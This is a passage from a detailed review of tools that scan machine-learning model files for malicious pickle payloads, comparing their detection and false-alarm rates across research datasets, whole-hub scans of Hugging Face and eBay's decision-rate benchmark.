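ModelAudit missed only two malicious files but wrongly flagged 91 safe ones. An overly broad vulnerability pattern and warnings about the user's old software caused some of these false alarms. In other files, ModelAudit misidentified the names of model parameters as dangerous Python functions. The number of false alarms would probably be lower if it excluded the software warnings, which are not about the file.

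ModelTracer had 40 misses mainly because it raises an alarm for only four system calls, which start a program, open or use a network connection, or change a file's permissions. A payload that reads or overwrites the user's files does not trigger any of them.

PickleBall blocked every malicious file under the rules it had generated for each of the 16 libraries. Its 51 false alarms depend heavily on the choice of libraries:

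| Library | Benign models | Blocked by PickleBall | Blocked by weights-only mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 36 | 51 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| flair | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| The other 11 | 149 | 0 | 0 |

The two YOLO libraries account for 44 of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall blocked. Many YOLO models refer to the same code by inconsistent names, such as `models.common.Conv` where PickleBall looks for `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. Excluding YOLO, PickleBall blocked 7 of 189 harmless models, or less than 4%, compared with 20% overall. PyTorch's weights-only mode loaded either all of a library's models or none. Because results cluster by library, the 252 harmless models are closer to 16 separate tests of a restricted loader, one per library, than to 252.

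PickleBall's analysis software cannot read certain newer features of Python, so Kellas and colleagues first edited some of the libraries by hand, changing fewer than ten lines of code and adding fewer than 100 lines of type information. Their standard for success was strict, though, because a model had to load, perform a task and give the same output as it did with Python's ordinary loader.

### What happened in the 37 files that ModelShield missed

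Ali and Case examined each of ModelShield's misses and published the causes.

| What the file did | Files |
|---|---|
| Printed text | 16 |
| Needed a Python package that the test computer lacked | 5 |
| Called a Windows function or program | 4 |
| Wrote a small file in a place of no importance | 4 |
| Failed because of a mistake in the payload | 2 |
| Looked for another file that did not come with the model | 2 |
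| Prepared some code but never ran it | 1 |
| Opened Python's debugger and waited for someone to type | 1 |
| Rebuilt an ordinary array of numbers | 1 |
| Contained no payload at all | 1 |

In these cases, ModelShield never recorded malicious behaviour and then failed to recognise it. Ali and Case are right that this distinguishes a gap in the test from a fault in the patterns. But nine of the payloads could work for a user who has the missing packages or runs Windows. With the packages installed, ModelShield's total rises to 52 of the 84 files.

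The file without a payload is a version of the language model RoBERTa that someone had mislabelled as malicious. PickleBall blocked it because none of its rules covered the model's library. The results table therefore counts this as a correct decision, although it was PickleBall's 52nd false alarm. Ali and Case kept the file in the test because removing it would not change the ranking of the tools.

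The array is a less clear case. It comes from a file that uses NumPy's `load` on data in memory. Kellas and colleagues describe the same function as a way to bring in a hidden payload, but Ali and Case call the file's imports benign.

### Intent, capability or harm

The 16 files that only print text are the largest group. Whether ModelShield was wrong to pass them depends on how "malicious" is defined.

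In everyday language, a malicious file is one intended to harm whoever loads it. A person labelling files can seldom know the intent behind them. One of the payloads writes a file named `YOUAREHACKED.txt`, which looks like a demonstration, but someone could have been testing whether an attack would work before uploading the real one. A scanner is even less able to determine intent, because the same bytes could come from a researcher or a criminal.

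The labels in the PickleBall dataset come closer to defining a malicious file by what it could do. Kellas and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to run arbitrary Python code, and every file they labelled malicious was supposed to call a function that a model has no reason to call. By this definition, a file that prints "hello" is a successful attack, because its author could have replaced `print` with a function that deletes the user's documents. The definition makes sense for a restricted loader, which has to stop the first unwanted call whatever that call does. But if every file that could run dangerous code counts as malicious, the harmless models that import `getattr` may count as malicious too, in which case ModelScan's false alarms would be correct.

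Ali and Case define "malicious" by the harm they observe during the test. This definition is closest to what a victim cares about, and it avoids labelling an ordinary model malicious because of an unusual import. However, a file's label then depends on the computer that runs it. The five files that needed extra packages counted as malicious only on a machine where those packages were installed.

The choice of what counts as malicious can reverse the ranking. If a file counts only when it could do harm on a suitable computer, 56 files are malicious: the 47 that ModelShield caught, the five with missing packages and the four for Windows. The other 28 then count as harmless.

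| Definition | Malicious files | ModelShield's F1 | PickleScan's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 84 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Could do harm | 56 | 0.91 | 0.74 at most |

PickleScan would do worse because it flagged 79 of the original 84 files, and at least 23 of those alarms would now be false, in addition to its existing 16. ModelShield would rise from fourth place to first without detecting any more files.

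This second definition is not neutral either, since 47 of the 56 harmful files are harmful according to ModelShield. It also separates payloads whose effects a victim would hardly be able to tell apart. Ali and Case treat four payloads that write small files as harmless, but they count running `touch`, which creates an empty file, as an attack because it starts another program.

A dataset could avoid much of this argument by recording whether someone had added code that the model does not need, what that code does, and which systems it works on, instead of giving each file a single verdict. Researchers could then calculate a scanner's score under whichever definition suits their purpose. Ali and Case's list of causes makes this possible for ModelShield, and a similar list for the other scanners would allow a fairer comparison.

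### SafePickle's scores

SafePickle, which classifies pickle files using only their mix of instructions, comes with a dataset of 727 labelled files. Ohayon and colleagues set some of the files aside for testing and compared SafePickle with five other tools. The best version of SafePickle was a random forest, which classifies each file by a vote among many small decision trees.

| Tool | Malicious files caught | Benign files cleared | F1 as reported |
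|---|---|---|---|
| SafePickle | 87.5% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Fickling | 57.1% | 85.7% | 62.8% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 0% | 19.2% |
| ModelScan | 100% | 0% | 18.7% |
| VirusTotal, by hash | 7.7% | 99.8% | 14.0% |
| ClamAV | 3.8% | 99.9% | 7.2% |

SafePickle's lead is smaller than it appears in the last column. Its percentages fit a test on 16 malicious and 130 benign files, about a fifth of the dataset, with 14 attacks caught and 4 false alarms. The usual formula gives an F1 of 0.82 for those numbers. Getting 0.90 requires averaging that score with a second F1, 0.98, for recognising benign files. The scores for PickleScan and ClamAV, by contrast, match the usual formula for malicious files alone. If all the tools are scored in the same way, SafePickle still comes first, but with 0.82 against Fickling's 0.63. With only 16 malicious files in the test, catching one more or one fewer would change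 its detection rate by about six percentage points.

If Fickling's F1 was calculated with the same formula as PickleScan's, the three percentages in its row are possible only if it was scored on 77 or 154 of the 727 files. It presumably failed on the rest. The files it could read may have been easier or harder than average, so comparing its scores with those of tools scored on different files gives little evidence of which is better.

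It is also strange that PickleScan cleared none of the benign files, since it cleared 236 of the 252 in Ali and Case's test. A random sample of 648 harmless models from Hugging Face would surely include some that PickleScan accepts. Ohayon and colleagues do not explain how they picked the files, but they complain that scanners wrongly flag many models, and they may have taken their benign examples from those. Such a collection would be useful for training a classifier on difficult cases but would be a poor measure of how often PickleScan raises a false alarm.

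#### How SafePickle does on unfamiliar files

A classifier can learn patterns specific to one collection of files and then fail on another. Ohayon and colleagues tested for this by training SafePickle on their own files and running it on the PickleBall dataset. They also trained it on part of the PickleBall dataset and tested it on the rest.

| Training files | Test files | Malicious files caught | Benign files cleared |
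|---|---|---|---|
| SafePickle's | SafePickle's | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| PickleBall's | PickleBall's | 85.9% | 96.2% |
| SafePickle's | PickleBall's | 93.0% | 60.8% |

SafePickle still caught most of the malicious files in the unfamiliar collection, but it flagged nearly four in ten of the benign ones. PickleScan did better on both counts in the same test, catching 97.2% of the malicious files and clearing 92.6% of the benign ones. One possible reason for SafePickle's false alarms is that the benign models come from so few libraries. If the classifier flags the usual mix of instructions in one library's files, it will get dozens of models wrong at once.

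Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 81.2% for SafePickle on the PickleBall dataset and conclude that it beats PickleBall, which scores 76.1%. The detection rates they report do not support this conclusion. By their count, the dataset has 82 malicious and 255 benign files. SafePickle flags 93.0% of the malicious files and clears 60.8% of the benign ones, which means about 76 correct alarms and 100 false ones, and an F1 of about 59%. Averaging this with the F1 for benign files raises it only to 67%. PickleBall's 76.1% does follow from its rates by the usual formula. PickleBall therefore scores higher than SafePickle, and PickleScan scores higher than both, at 86.8%.

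ModelScan's result in the same test is probably a mistake. Ohayon and colleagues reported that it flagged every benign file in the PickleBall dataset, while two other research teams report 16 false alarms. Ohayon's team counted any issue in ModelScan's output as a detection, and the error seems to lie in that procedure.

SafePickle also caught all five files in a small set of working malware, while PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four. In a set disguised to evade scanners, SafePickle caught all nine files. Neither set contained a harmless file, so a tool that flagged everything would also have had a perfect score, and the 39% false alarm rate is needed to interpret these results.

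### Why Fickling's results disagree

Fickling's results differ the most from test to test. Besides the tests already described, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested it on 3,000 harmless models and 85 malicious ones that MalHug had found.

| Test | Malicious files caught | Benign files cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, own files | 100% | 99% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 85 of 85 | 166 of 3,000 |
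| Ohayon and colleagues, own files | 57% | 86% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall dataset | 88% | 57% |
| Ali and Case, PickleBall dataset | 2 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| Ali and Case, malicious models from Hugging Face | 33 of 41 | Not tested |

Differences between versions probably don't explain much of this. Trail of Bits announced the new scanner for machine learning files in September 2025, and Ali and Case used version 0.1.11, which came out the following May. That version's documentation, Trail of Bits' *fickling 0.1.11* (2026), includes the scanner. Ali and Case also got detection rates of both 2% and 80% with what appears to be the same version.

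The mode of use matters more. Fickling has two ways of checking a file, which its page on PyPI, *Fickling*, describes separately:

- The machine learning mode enforces the allowlist of safe imports during loading. Trail of Bits measured this mode.
- The general safety check is for pickles of any kind. It reports such things as a call to `eval`, which runs text as code, or a variable that the program sets and never uses. The command-line tool performs this check.

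Pradhan and colleagues used the general check, which flagged 94% of their harmless models. They attribute this to its list of permitted imports. The list includes Python's internal modules, but ordinary PyTorch models also import functions from PyTorch, so a check using a list designed for general use would flag nearly all of them. The 99% from Trail of Bits and the 6% from Pradhan and colleagues are therefore results for two different checks with the same name. Ali and Case do not state which one they ran, but they scanned files without loading them, which suggests the general check.

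The Trail of Bits figures are also favourable because the developers took both their clean test files and the files used to build the allowlist from Hugging Face, and do not say that they kept the two groups separate. An allowlist will accept the files it was built from, and its results on models from less popular libraries could be much worse.

#### Archives and crashes

Ali and Case report that Fickling could not open PyTorch archives and crashed on some pickle instructions. In their test on malicious models from Hugging Face, Fickling caught all 19 plain pickles but only 4 of the 9 PyTorch files. The PickleBall dataset contains many PyTorch models, so one would expect Fickling to do poorly on it.

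Fickling can read PyTorch archives if the user installs an optional component and calls the right function. Kellas and colleagues used Fickling to list the callables in models from 1,500 popular repositories, and only 74 repositories failed, some because of download problems. Ali and Case measured how the basic tool handles an archive. Their result is useful because many users will run the tool that way, but it does not measure how well Fickling recognises a malicious pickle.

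Even a tool that cannot open archives should not get Fickling's score. It was wrong about 334 of 336 files, so anyone who reversed all its verdicts would have an almost perfect scanner. The explanation probably lies in how Ali and Case counted crashes. Imagine that Fickling crashed on every file except two malicious ones, which it flagged. There are three simple ways to score that:

| Rule for a crash | Malicious files caught | False alarms |
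|---|---|---|
| Counts as an alarm | 84 of 84 | 252 |
| Counts as a pass | 2 of 84 | 0 |
| Counts as a mistake | 2 of 84 | 252 |

Only the last rule produces the published figures, though Ali and Case do not explain which rule they used. Both groups include PyTorch archives, so it is very unlikely, though possible, that Fickling read and flagged all the harmless files but crashed on nearly all the malicious ones.

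Which of the three rules is best depends on what happens to files the scanner cannot read. A company that refuses them should count a crash as an alarm, and one that accepts them should count it as a pass. Researchers who don't know what their readers will do can report failed scans separately, as Qin and colleagues do. A more informative test of Fickling would run its machine learning mode on the PickleBall dataset, with the archives opened properly.

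### Harmless files that the scanner has already passed

One problem with benign test files is that researchers may have to assume they are safe, as Pradhan and colleagues did with 3,000 models. Their paper is mainly about evasion, and the five publicly available tools it tested missed its new attacks in roughly half of the trials. To measure false alarms as well, the researchers chose pickle-based text-generation models with the most likes on Hugging Face, then checked that Hugging Face's own scanners had not flagged them.

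Those scanners include PickleScan and Guardian, which comes from the makers of ModelScan. Pradhan and colleagues then ran the public versions of PickleScan and ModelScan on the same models, and neither raised any false alarms.

That result was almost certain before the test began. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 60 of every 1,000 harmless models. If a researcher uses it to select harmless models, those 60 never enter the collection. The scanner then passes the remaining 940, and its false alarm rate appears to be zero when it is really 6%. The selection can also hide malicious models that the scanner misses, because they enter the collection labelled "harmless" and passing them again counts as correct.

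Fickling did not have this advantage, because Hugging Face does not use it to scan uploads. Comparing its 2,834 false alarms with PickleScan's zero is therefore unfair, although selection alone can't explain such a large gap. ModelTracer also raised no false alarms, and Hugging Face does not use it either, so its result is more persuasive than PickleScan's. The result also agrees with ModelTracer's record on the 252 benign models in the PickleBall dataset.

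The refusal rate also depends on the type of model. PyTorch's weights-only mode refused 54 of the 3,000 models (1.8%), compared with 38% in the PickleBall dataset. Popular text-generation models mostly contain plain weights, which this mode accepts, whereas all the YOLO, flair and PyAnnote models in the PickleBall dataset need something other than plain weights. The 1.8% figure is therefore of very little use to someone who works with image-recognition models.

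To avoid favouring one scanner, researchers have to decide whether a file is harmless by some means other than that scanner's verdict. Ohayon and colleagues read the code in each file, but they may have picked files that PickleScan was bound to flag. Kellas and colleagues consulted scanner warnings but did not exclude every model that had one, and they looked up unexpected callables in the library's source code. The 6% from their collection is therefore the most believable of the three figures for PickleScan's false alarms, at least for popular models from the libraries they chose.

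## Scans of whole model hubs

Malicious files make up a quarter of the PickleBall dataset but only a tiny part of a public hub. Researchers therefore have to scan ordinary uploads in bulk to learn how many malicious models are online and how many false alarms a scanner would raise. Several teams have done this since 2024, and their headline figures range from 14 to 352,000, mainly because they counted different things.

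### The 2024 scans

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) ran their dynamic scanner, ModelTracer, on 12,973 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 86. One author examined these by hand, a more experienced one reviewed the findings, and they judged 14 to be malicious. Nine opened a backdoor, three opened a web browser, and two ran trivial commands, one of which printed "pwnd!". The other 72 opened a network socket on the local machine and closed it immediately, probably to test the connection.

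The researchers also inspected a random sample of 383 models for attacks that ModelTracer had missed and found none. This is weak evidence that it missed none, because malicious models are rare. If ModelTracer had missed 100 of them, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger scan. The static scanner MalHug ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese company Ant Group. It scanned 705,991 models, over 90% of those on the hub in July 2024, and identified 91 as malicious. Of these, 76 were pickle-based and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

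MalHug first searches for risky functions and then analyses what the code does with them. The main risky functions and operations appeared 3,960 times in model files. The function `getattr` accounted for 3,775 of these, and the researchers found no misuse of it. They reviewed the suspicious code by hand. Their 91 malicious models include both attacks and demonstrations by other researchers.

The two totals can't be added together because both teams probably counted some of the same models. Ten of the 91 models came from a single account. Zhao and colleagues print the backdoor code from one of these ten, and it matches the code that Casey and colleagues found in nine files, apart from the server's address.

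### Protect AI's 352,000 issues

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. It reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. If each of those models is a separate repository, Protect AI flagged one repository in 27, nearly 300 times MalHug's rate.

Protect AI's scanner flags code execution whatever the author's intent, so its total includes dangerous capabilities in harmless models. The total also counts each issue in a model separately, with almost seven per model on average. The gap between the two totals therefore does not mean that MalHug missed nearly everything. Protect AI does not say how many of the 51,700 models its staff checked by hand or how many were attacks.

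Journalists have nevertheless used the figure as evidence of a growing threat. In May 2026, The Next Web (2026) wrote that the problem of malicious models on Hugging Face "has not been contained. It has scaled", and then cited Protect AI's numbers. Those numbers were 13 months old by then, and a single cumulative total cannot show whether the threat is growing.

### Dynamic scans in 2026

Dynamic scanners are slow, so their developers have tested them on part of a hub. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) presents RE-MOAT, which compares a model's effects on the computer with a list of what its framework normally does at that stage of the model's lifecycle. The researchers collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 and analysed the 77,974 that needed no extra software packages. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and the researchers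 confirmed by hand that all were malicious. They only loaded the models, so the scan could not find threats that act after loading.

Ali and Case used ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. They continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and reported another 105 malicious models among 224,164. That is about one model in 2,100, a slightly higher rate than the one in 2,600 they had found there in the spring.

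At the spring rate, ModelShield would have found about 16 malicious models on the other two hubs, but it found none. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, although the uploads are not independent, since three accounts published 19 of the 41 malicious models. Most of the 41 look like attempts to get past scanners, and anyone trying to get past Hugging Face's scanners has a reason to upload there. The other hubs are not necessarily safe. A few months later, ModelScope had to remove accounts that were spreading a cryptocurrency miner in fake Qwen2 repositories.

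When ModelShield found the 41 models, 35 had no recorded downloads and had probably reached nobody. The other six had 424 downloads between them. In September 2026, 29 of the 41 were still online.

A single copy of ModelShield can analyse about 4,856 models a day, not counting download time. Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper on differences between pickle loaders. One copy would need about a year and a half to analyse them all, so a full scan would require many copies running in parallel.

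### Issues, flags and confirmed models

The table sets the scans side by side. A dash means that the researchers gave no figure.

| Scan | What it covered | Findings before confirmation | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 files | 86 flagged files | 14 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models | 3,960 uses of risky functions and operations | 91 |
| Protect AI | 4.47 million model versions | 352,000 issues in 51,700 models | – |
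| RE-MOAT | 77,974 files | 23 flagged files | 23 |
| ModelShield, spring 2026 | 145,000 models | – | 41 |
| ModelShield, to August 2026 | 224,164 models | – | 105 |

An issue is a single finding. A file can have several issues, a repository several files, and a model several versions, so the number of issues can grow without anyone uploading another dangerous model.

Scanners can flag harmless models. Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 pickle-based files in popular repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of them "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found no malicious code. Most were image-recognition models from the YOLO family that used `getattr` legitimately.

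Even confirmed totals depend on how researchers define "malicious". Casey and colleagues counted a file that only ran a command to print "pwnd!". Ali and Case count running such a command as malicious, but not printing the same text directly from Python.

The samples also differ. MalHug examined models that had accumulated over more than two years, by which time Hugging Face could have removed some of the malicious ones, while ModelShield examined new uploads within hours or weeks. MalHug found one malicious model in about 7,800. The higher rate in 2026 therefore does not show that attacks tripled. Düzgün found five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories, but this does not show that attacks fell, because the search was for threats in GGUF files.

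Casey and colleagues also report that Hugging Face failed to flag 62% of the files in "unsafe" formats, which can carry a payload, though most files in those formats don't. They "exploited" 96% of the files they tried, meaning that they could add a payload to their own copies, as they could with almost any pickle. Both percentages are easily mistaken for counts of malicious models.

### The 10,000-model check

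To check for malicious models that their own scan had missed, Ali and Case ran four static scanners (ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit) on 10,000 of their models. Of these, 565 were flagged by at least one scanner. The researchers inspected the flagged models by hand and confirmed only 8 as malicious. The other 557 used functions on the scanners' denylists for harmless purposes.

ModelShield found 5 of the 8 models. Two of the models it missed crashed the loading software before their payloads could run. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing harmful with it, so it did not fully match any of ModelShield's patterns.

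Five out of eight is a detection rate of 63%, but with so few models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The static scanners' combined score of eight out of eight doesn't measure their detection rate, because the researchers looked for malicious models only among those these scanners had flagged.

On the PickleBall dataset, the same researchers reported that Fickling flagged every harmless file and ModelAudit flagged 36%. In this check, all four scanners together flagged less than 6% of the harmless models. Fickling cannot have flagged every PyTorch model, or the total would have been in the thousands. This supports the suspicion that its 252 false alarms on the PickleBall dataset were mostly crashes scored as mistakes. ModelAudit's lower rate in this check probably reflects the mix of files, since the PickleBall dataset contains only pickle-based models.

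### Static scanners on the 41 malicious models

Ali and Case also ran the static scanners on the 41 malicious models from their spring scan.

| Format | Models | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | 19 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 16 |
| PyTorch | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| joblib | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| NumPy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Dill, an extension of pickle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
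| scikit-learn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 41 | 12 (29%) | 23 (56%) | 33 (80%) | 38 (93%) |

ModelShield has a perfect score on these models because the table includes only models it found. Any malicious model that a static scanner caught and ModelShield missed would be left out. The 10,000-model check has the opposite bias. Neither result is a fair comparison of ModelShield with the static scanners, but together they show that each approach finds models the other misses.

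ModelShield's perfect score even includes the model with the hidden `touch` command, which it at first passed as harmless.

The comparison among the static scanners has a different bias, because 11 of the 41 repositories mention ModelScan in their names, mostly with words such as "bypass". Their uploaders had presumably first checked that ModelScan would miss them. That helps explain why ModelScan caught 29% of these models but 89% of the malicious files in the PickleBall dataset. The 29% is a reasonable guide to how ModelScan performs against people who test their files on it first, but a much weaker guide to how it performs against attackers who don't.

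ModelAudit missed three pickles that referred to network modules because it hung indefinitely while scanning them. A user who rejected any file whose scan didn't finish would have been safe. Fickling caught all the plain pickles, and ModelAudit caught everything else. Together, the two tools found all 41 models, although Ali and Case write in their summary that some of the models escaped every other scanner.

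Hugging Face's scanners had flagged 6 of the 41 models, and some files in a seventh, when ModelShield found them. This is surprising because Hugging Face runs PickleScan, which caught 23 of the 41 in Ali and Case's test. They do not explain the difference. They may have counted mild warnings that do not change a model's label on Hugging Face, or used a newer version of PickleScan.

### Why 41 is a minimum

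The true number of malicious models in the spring scan was almost certainly above 41. If ModelShield's detection rate of five in eight held for the whole scan, there would have been about 66, and the static scanners may have missed others.

ModelShield misses payloads that never run during the test, and it did not cover every upload. Ali and Case limited files to 5 gigabytes and each analysis to 300 seconds. They excluded several uncommon frameworks and could not count models that their owners had deleted before the scan reached them.

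At least 41 models carry a working payload by the researchers' definition, but most of the 41 appear to be demonstrations, so the number of criminal attacks could be below 41.

### How common pickle files are

All 41 models used pickle or a format that relies on it, so the share of pickle-based models on a hub affects how many files need close inspection. Estimates of that share vary.

| Date | Sample | Share with pickle |
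|---|---|---|
| March 2024, Casey and colleagues | 22,834 model files from the 4,023 most downloaded repositories | 38% of files |
| July 2024, Zhao and colleagues | Nearly all of Hugging Face | 55% of models |
| March 2025, Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 44.9% of repositories |
| June 2026, Qin and colleagues | 10,023 repositories with over 1,000 downloads a month, all created in the previous year | 9.3% of repositories |

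Kellas and colleagues also found that 21% of repositories in March 2025 offered only pickle-based models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Repositories with at least one pickle had 2.1 billion downloads a month, but 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many of these users may never have opened the pickle. The more than 400 million monthly downloads from pickle-only repositories are therefore a better guide to how often people depend on the format.

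The newest estimate is much lower mainly because it leaves out older repositories, not because of how it identifies pickles. Qin and colleagues checked 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle and ruled out only 580. One pickle-based model they counted, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

For GGUF, the count of the whole hub that Faisal reported works out at 7% of repositories in November 2026.

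### False alarms at the scale of a hub

Suppose that a hub uses a static scanner on the 105,000 Hugging Face models from the spring scan, and that 41 of them are malicious. ModelScan's results on the PickleBall dataset give a recall of 89.3% and a false positive rate of 6.3%. The expected numbers of alerts are:

- true alerts: 41 × 89.3% ≈ 37
- false alerts: 104,959 × 6.3% ≈ 6,700

Only about one alert in 180 would be correct. At ten minutes per alert, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than half a year to check them all. Better recall would hardly help, because malicious models are so rare that a scanner that caught all 41 would add only four true alerts.

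For half of its alerts to be right, the scanner could raise only as many false alarms as true ones, which means 37 in 104,959 harmless models, or about one in 2,800. The next table shows how many false alarms to expect at the rates measured in different tests. DITTO, Qin and colleagues' own scanner, uses a language model to judge what a pickle does with each unusual callable.

| Scanner and test | False positive rate | False alerts in 105,000 models |
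|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, PickleBall dataset | 6.3% | About 6,700 |
| Four static scanners together, 10,000-model check | 5.6% | About 5,900 |
| DITTO, its developers' dataset | 0.7% | About 730 |
| RE-MOAT, 77,974 files from Hugging Face | None observed | Probably no more than 4 |

A small test cannot show that a scanner is accurate enough for a hub. ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files in the PickleBall dataset, but a scanner with a false positive rate of 1% would get the same result about one time in twelve. On this hub, such a scanner would raise more than 1,000 false alarms. RE-MOAT's result is far stronger evidence because it comes from a sample about 300 times larger.

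The figure of 6,700 false alerts is probably too high for ModelScan alone. Its 6.3% false-positive rate comes from pickle-based files, and it would not flag a model that contained only safetensors. If only 9.3% of the 105,000 models contained a pickle, as in Qin and colleagues' sample of popular new repositories, there would be about 620 false alerts, and still only about one alert in 18 would be right. The figure of 37 true alerts is also optimistic, since ModelScan caught only 12 of the 41 models when Ali and Case tested it on them.

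A hub can reduce the work by running a fast static scanner first, then a dynamic scanner on only the models it flags. ModelShield would need about 33 hours to examine 6,700 flagged models, compared with three weeks for all 105,000. But the combination would miss every malicious model that either scanner missed. To avoid that, the hub would have to run both scanners on every model and have people investigate every alert from either one.

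## Tests of whether a scanner can handle a file at all

The accuracy tests differed in how they counted files that a scanner could not read. Such files matter for security because an attacker who cannot disguise a payload may still be able to put it in one.

### eBay's six outcomes

In August 2026, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay published *Beyond F1*, a benchmark that measures how often ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling reach a verdict. They tested the scanners on 170 files they had made for the purpose.

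The researchers sorted the files into 145 families, each made up of one specimen and any variants of it, such as copies under other names. Of these families, 135 contain a single file. Counting by family prevents a scanner from getting credit five times for recognising five identical copies. The researchers built 70 families to be malicious and 65 to be harmless. The other 10 are damaged pickles, which they deliberately left unlabelled.

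Each scan could end in one of six ways:

- **Detected:** the scan finished and reported a relevant security problem.
- **Clean:** the scan finished and reported no such problem.
- **Not applicable:** the scanner does not claim to support the format.
- **Incomplete:** the scan did not lead to a definite judgement.
- **Error:** the scanner failed to run, or the researchers' software could not read its output.
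- **Non-security finding:** the scanner reported something else, such as a fault in the file's structure or a licensing problem.

Only "detected" and "clean" are definitive verdicts. The researchers reviewed all 510 results and did not treat every unusual exit code as a failure, because a scanner may use one to report a malicious file.

They then calculated two decision rates. *D* is the number of families on which a scanner gave a verdict that they could mark as right or wrong:

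*D* = true positives + false positives + true negatives + false negatives

corpus-wide decision rate = *D* ÷ 145

labelled-family decision rate = *D* ÷ 135

The damaged pickles have no right answer, so they never count towards *D*. The corpus-wide rate therefore cannot exceed 135 ÷ 145, or 93.1%, even for a scanner that handles every file. The labelled-family rate, which can reach 100%, is easier to interpret.

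| | ModelScan | ModelAudit | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious families caught, of 70 | 22 | 70 | 60 |
| Harmless families flagged, of 65 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Harmless families cleared, of 65 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Labelled families without a verdict, of 135 | 68 | 0 | 25 |
| Corpus-wide decision rate | 46.2% | 93.1% | 75.9% |
| Labelled-family decision rate | 49.6% | 100% | 81.5% |

None of the three scanners marked any malicious family as safe. When a scanner missed an attack, it was always because it had returned no verdict on the file.

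### A perfect score on half the files

ModelScan gave a verdict on 67 labelled families, 22 malicious and 45 harmless. All the verdicts were correct, so its precision, recall and F1 on those families were 100%. It gave no verdict on the other 68, 48 of which were malicious. If those 48 are counted as missed, its recall falls to 31% (22 of 70) and its F1 to 48%.

ModelScan also never reported a format as unsupported, so measuring format coverage by the absence of such reports would give it 100%. The same run could therefore be cited as evidence of full coverage and perfect accuracy, even though ModelScan missed more than two thirds of the attacks.

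Lan and colleagues do not explain why so many scans were incomplete. They allowed ModelScan 60 seconds per file, and 95% of its runs ended within about 16 seconds, so the time limit cannot be the main reason. The result is also hard to reconcile with the tests on the PickleBall dataset, where two teams reported a ModelScan verdict on all 336 files. eBay's files may have some unusual feature that ModelScan cannot handle, or the slightly older version of ModelScan that eBay used may have had a fault. The other teams may also have counted failed scans as passes. Someone could find the cause by examining the raw scanner output from eBay's benchmark, which is public.

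A company that rejected files only when ModelScan raised an alarm would have let in 48 of the 70 malicious families. If it also rejected every file without a verdict, it would have blocked all 70, along with 20 of the 65 harmless ones.

ModelAudit also kept out all 70, but it wrongly flagged 60 of the 65 harmless families. On these files, ModelScan with a strict rule for unfinished scans therefore does better, although its decision rate is half of ModelAudit's. Lan and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their counts.

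A decision rate counts every verdict, whether or not it is correct. Fickling flagged all 110 labelled families that it judged, 60 malicious and 50 harmless, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. A program that flagged every file without opening it would have a labelled-family decision rate of 100%. The share of all 135 labelled families that received a correct verdict was 56% for ModelAudit, 50% for ModelScan and 44% for Fickling. These scores are close, but ModelAudit's errors are false alarms and ModelScan's are missing verdicts.

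### What a second scanner added

In all 48 cases where ModelScan failed on a malicious family, ModelAudit and Fickling each caught it. Lan and colleagues call this "recovery" and conclude that a second scanner can serve as a fallback.

However, ModelAudit also flagged all 20 harmless families on which ModelScan had failed. It flagged all 68 families, harmless and malicious alike, so a company would have got the same result by rejecting them without a second scan. A useful fallback would have to clear at least some of the harmless files.

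The table compares rules for rejecting a file. Lan and colleagues report the results for ModelAudit alone and for all three scanners together, and the other rows are calculated from their counts.

| A file is rejected if | Malicious families stopped, of 70 | Harmless families stopped, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan raises an alarm | 22 | 0 |
| ModelScan raises an alarm or gives no verdict | 70 | 20 |
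| ModelAudit raises an alarm | 70 | 60 |
| ModelScan or Fickling raises an alarm | 70 | 50 |
| Any of the three raises an alarm | 70 | 60 |
| ModelScan raises an alarm, or gives no verdict and ModelAudit raises an alarm | 70 | 20 |

Using ModelAudit only where ModelScan fails works better than running both scanners on every file and acting on any alarm. The second approach would flag 40 of the 45 harmless families that ModelScan correctly cleared, because ModelAudit raises false alarms on them.

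In Lan and colleagues' test, Fickling added no detections to the other two scanners, because ModelAudit had already caught all 70 malicious families. But Fickling would add 48 detections, along with 50 false alarms, for someone who runs only ModelScan.

### Harmless files that resemble attacks

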